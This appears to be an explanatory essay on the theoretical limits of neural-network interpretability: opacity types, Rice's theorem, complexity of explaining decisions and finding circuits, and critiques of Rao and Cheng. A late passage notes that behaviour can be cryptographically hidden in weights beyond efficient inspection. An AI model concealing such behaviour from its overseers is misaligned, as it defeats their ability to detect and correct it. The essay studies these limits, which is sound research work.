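If every multiplication counts as relevant, large networks are essentially opaque to everyone. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token does roughly that many multiplications, which would take a person more than 3,000 years at one a second. Computer weather forecasts are opaque in the same way, although meteorologists understand how their models work. Essential opacity is therefore a problem only if explaining a model requires the steps that nobody can survey.

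Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes kinds of opacity by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could get it.

| Kind | Who does not know | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | The person affected | A bank refuses credit and keeps its reasons to itself | Disclosure |
| Standard | The experts as well | Nobody at the bank can say how its network reached the decision | Research, if it succeeds |
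| Deep | The experts, whatever they do | What a dataset might one day reveal about someone | None |

Interpretability research targets standard opacity. Müller's argument for deep opacity is about data rather than weights. An analyst can find out what a known method extracts from a dataset, but not what a future method might extract or what the data might reveal when combined with another dataset. The same worry applies to a model's weights if the question is what anyone could ever learn from them about the people in the training data.

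Even so, a guarantee is sometimes possible without knowing what future methods will be. Müller describes a survey in which half the respondents, chosen by coin toss, answer at random and the other half answer truthfully. If 40% say yes, about 30% of people would truthfully say yes, because the random half contributes 25 percentage points and the truthful half the other 15. But a single recorded "yes" only triples the odds that the respondent's true answer is yes. No future method can extract more from that record, because it contains no further information about the true answer.

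A person may also understand how a network learned without understanding how it predicts, or vice versa. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines, but nobody could explain how the millions of trained weights distinguish cats from dogs.

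*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* argues that the learning process is opaque too, because we can know the rule for each step without understanding what the weights do over many steps. Small differences in the starting weights can grow, each update depends on the results of earlier ones, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of this opacity may be impossible to remove.

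Training may be too sensitive to small differences for anyone to predict its result, but an investigator who has the final weights can study them without knowing why training arrived there. Similarly, nobody may be able to predict which way a ball placed on the ridge of a roof will roll, but anyone can see afterwards where it landed.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to nearly every question about what programs compute. He proved that if the functions of some programs have a property and those of others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property.

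For example, suppose an algorithm could tell whether a program ever prints 7. Given any program P and an input for it, we could write a new program that first runs P on that input, discards the result, and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when P halts, so the algorithm would also decide halting, which is impossible. The proof for other properties replaces "print 7" with a program that has the property. (If a program that never prints anything has the property, we use the opposite property instead.)

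The theorem rules out a single method that works for infinitely many programs, but it does not make any particular network opaque, because a yes-or-no question about one network has a fixed answer. An ordinary network also has finitely many possible inputs and always stops, so someone could in principle run it on all of them. The theorem also covers only a program's function, not its text. It is easy to check, for instance, whether the text contains a certain instruction.

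A network that controls an unlimited memory, however, can act as a Turing machine's transition table, so Rice's theorem applies to the family of all such systems. Real memories are finite, though they can be very large.

In practice that is far too much work. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a number with 237 digits, so nobody will ever run even a small image classifier on all of them. The question is whether there is a much faster way to get the answer.

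### The cost of explaining one decision

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is easy to check and a fast method for finding solutions would also solve a huge number of other problems that have no known fast method. Most theorists believe no such method exists. The hardness results below depend on this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, or on similar ones.

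*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation it takes to explain single decisions in different kinds of model. Its example is a journal whose software rejects a submission. The submission's author might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted, or for a short list of facts that guarantee rejection, such as having more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points. The author might also ask how many possible submissions with certain features would be accepted.

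They applied these questions to ReLU networks, linear models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the answer? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the answer? | NP-complete | Tractable | Believed harder than NP-complete |
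| Does this set of facts guarantee the answer? | Tractable | Tractable | As hard as an NP-complete problem |
| How many inputs with these features get a yes? | Tractable | Believed harder still | Believed harder still |

The smallest change that flips a linear model's answer is easy to find, because the inputs can be ranked by how much each adds to the sum. Suppose the model says yes when 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ is at least 2.5, and all three inputs are 1, so the sum is 6. Setting *x*₁ to 0 removes the most but leaves 3, which is still a yes. Setting *x*₂ to 0 as well leaves 1, which is a no, so the smallest change involves two inputs.

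Networks have no such order in general, because they can compute any logical formula. When the inputs are bits, max(0, 1 − *x*) computes "not *x*", and max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂". Someone can therefore turn a logic puzzle into a network that outputs 1 only for the puzzle's solutions. Finding out whether the network ever outputs 1 is then as hard as finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

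A few layers are enough to make these questions hard. Barceló and colleagues also show, under a further assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for a certain class of networks with 36 layers than for the same class with 6. In their table, linear models are easier to explain than decision diagrams on one question and harder on another. This would make computational complexity an awkward definition of interpretability, and they don't claim it is the right one.

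### The cost of finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the neurons inside layered networks, treating each as a separate part. One question is whether any circuit with at most *u* neurons gives the network's output by itself. Deciding this is NP-complete for one known input and believed to be harder for all possible inputs. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal or replacement changes the output is also NP-complete for known inputs.

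The search remains hard even when it is restricted to small circuits. The attention heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B form 56,280 pairs, about 6.3 million sets of three and about 522 million sets of four, so each extra head multiplies the number of sets by roughly 100. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm for their circuit problems can avoid this kind of growth for every network, even if the network is shallow. They also prove that, under these assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

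Some useful questions are tractable:

- An investigator can find every neuron that responds strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another by running the network on both lists.
- An investigator can check whether a behaviour survives the removal of any neurons from a small group. A group of 20 has 1,048,576 subsets, which is manageable however large the rest of the network is.
- An investigator can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output on a known input and contains at least one identified neuron whose removal changes that output.

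An investigator can find a quasi-minimal circuit by listing the neurons and deleting them in order. The full network works and the empty one normally doesn't, so some deletion must break it. The investigator can test halfway along the list, then repeatedly halve the stretch that must contain a breaking point. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs.

The result may be far from the smallest circuit. In the six-node example from Hadad and colleagues, the circuit still works after node 6 is deleted but breaks if node 5 is deleted next, so the search stops with five nodes even though node 1 alone is enough. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular method that removes components one at a time. The method runs too fast to be a general way of finding minimal circuits, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones.

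### What worst cases imply about trained networks

If the conjectures are true, every efficient algorithm for these problems fails on some networks. The theorems don't show how common such networks are, or whether training ever produces them. They describe how the computation needed grows with network size, so they don't show how much any one network would need.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice. Deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is the standard NP-complete problem, yet existing solvers often do it well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these solvers by translating circuit problems about known inputs into such formulas. This translation is not available for circuits that must work on every input, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

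They nevertheless think that trained networks are hard cases too. Their evidence is that current methods often find circuits that fail outside the data used to find them, contain unnecessary parts or change with the search settings. This evidence is weak because hard problems would produce these failures, but poor methods would too.

Finding a working circuit may be easy in a network where finding the smallest one is hard, and many practical questions don't need the smallest. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 repeatedly and found a working circuit every time, so working circuits are not rare there. But the few connections common to all the circuits were usually enough to produce the right name, so the full circuits were far larger than most sentences required.

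### How much a short explanation must get wrong

Even with unlimited computation, an explanation might be too long for anyone to understand. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures how complex an explanation is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs. The paper's main theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output on at least one input. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its shortest program would also compute the model's function, so the model couldn't be more complex than the explanation.

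This is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definition, which assigns complexity to the function rather than to the network that computes it. On twenty-bit strings, the parity table and the running exclusive-or therefore have the same complexity, although the table is much longer. A network with billions of weights could likewise have an exact behavioural explanation far shorter than its list of weights.

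The theorem also guarantees only that there is at least one error. Suppose a model computes the parity of twenty bits but gives the opposite answer on 100 strings chosen at random. Specifying those strings takes about 1,475 bits. Leaving them out gives a much shorter explanation, "it computes parity", which is wrong on about one string in 10,500. An auditor could ignore such errors if they were harmless, but not if they were the cases in which a model approves fraudulent payments.

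Rao tries to put a minimum on the size of the error, but the attempts don't succeed as stated:

- For the worst error on any input, his minimum is the smallest possible gap between the right output and a wrong one. If outputs can vary continuously, that gap can be as small as we like, so the minimum is zero.
- He claims that the average error of a simpler explanation is always above zero. This fails if some inputs never occur, because an explanation can be wrong on those without affecting the average.
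- He claims that for nearly all random yes-or-no functions, explanations slightly shorter than the full table of answers are wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation could store 60% of a large table and give the more common answer for the rest, so it would be wrong on at most 20%. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.
- He claims a minimum error for every function whose slope stays within a given limit. A function that always returns 0 meets this condition, and "it always returns 0" explains it perfectly.

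The corrected result for random functions still shows that some functions have no short, accurate explanation, but it doesn't show that any particular model computes one. It supports a weak version of Rao's policy conclusion, that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Rao also argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate over a limited range of inputs, which is often all an auditor needs.

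Lillicrap and Kording argue more concretely that explanations are likely to be long because the world contains many facts that don't follow from a few principles. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and a system that knows such things about thousands of objects has to store them.

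People can understand a system without memorising its contents. A librarian can explain how a catalogue works without reciting it. An explanation of a language model could likewise describe how the model retrieves and combines facts without listing them. It couldn't replace the model, but people could use it to answer many questions about how the model works. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a long program with clear parts can be easier to follow than a short, cryptic one.

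### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a stronger claim than Rao. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a set of rules that people can read describes everything a language model does.
2. That set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from if-then rules after interviewing specialists.
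3. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. Therefore no such set of rules exists.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that readable rules can't fully capture.

The history behind step 3 covers only the expert systems people managed to write. The contradiction requires every possible set of readable rules to be weaker, which the failure of past projects can't show. A ReLU network is itself a large set of simple rules, since each unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Nobody can take in billions of these rules at once, but that is a problem of length and organisation, which better descriptions might reduce.

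Cheng anticipates this reply and argues that the obstacle is structural. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose every cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the gap between the bones and many other things that affect one another. According to Cheng, discrete rules can't capture quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another. But a few equations can describe such quantities, as Newton's laws do for planets that all attract one another. A language model's weights also don't vary continuously, because the model runs on a digital computer, which stores each weight in a limited number of bits.

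Even if no set of rules captured everything a model does, what the rules missed would not necessarily be the valuable part. It could include memorised errors and useless quirks. Researchers have also partly explained some useful abilities, such as addition in Llama-3.1-8B.

Cheng adds that a larger AI system couldn't solve the problem by explaining a smaller one, because someone would have to explain the larger system. But people can test an explanation without understanding its source. For example, He and colleagues' certificates limit false claims about a circuit no matter how badly the search for it worked. Cheng objects only to the hope of a complete explanation, and accepts that local and approximate ones have scientific and safety value.

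### Concealment and the hope for better methods

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to mislead the investigator. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide differences in a network's behaviour that no efficient inspection of its weights will detect. This limits our ability to find deliberately hidden behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training hides anything in the same way.

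Optimists can accept these limits and still think interpretability's present shortcomings are practical. Lillicrap and Kording are doubtful, but they allow that people may eventually understand a trained image classifier, because many things that once seemed impossible proved possible. Researchers have all the information about such a network and can run any experiment on it. Adolfi and colleagues say their results should not paralyse the field. They suggest finding out which features of a network make a question hard, checking whether those features stay small in real networks, and designing easier questions whose answers are still useful.

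This is a good reply to the theorems on the limits of computation. Nobody needs a method that works on every possible network, and a method that exploits the structure of trained networks could succeed without contradicting those theorems. It is also a good reply to Cheng, whose argument assumes that nobody could write better rules than the ones people have written so far.

Better interpretability methods may find much shorter explanations than researchers have now, but no exact explanation can be shorter than the shortest program for the function the machine has learned. If that program is still too long to understand, people will have to accept explanations with some errors or ask narrower questions.

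While its assumptions hold, the cryptographic limit applies to every efficient inspection method, including those not yet invented. Protection against that kind of concealment therefore has to come from controlling who trains the model and how.
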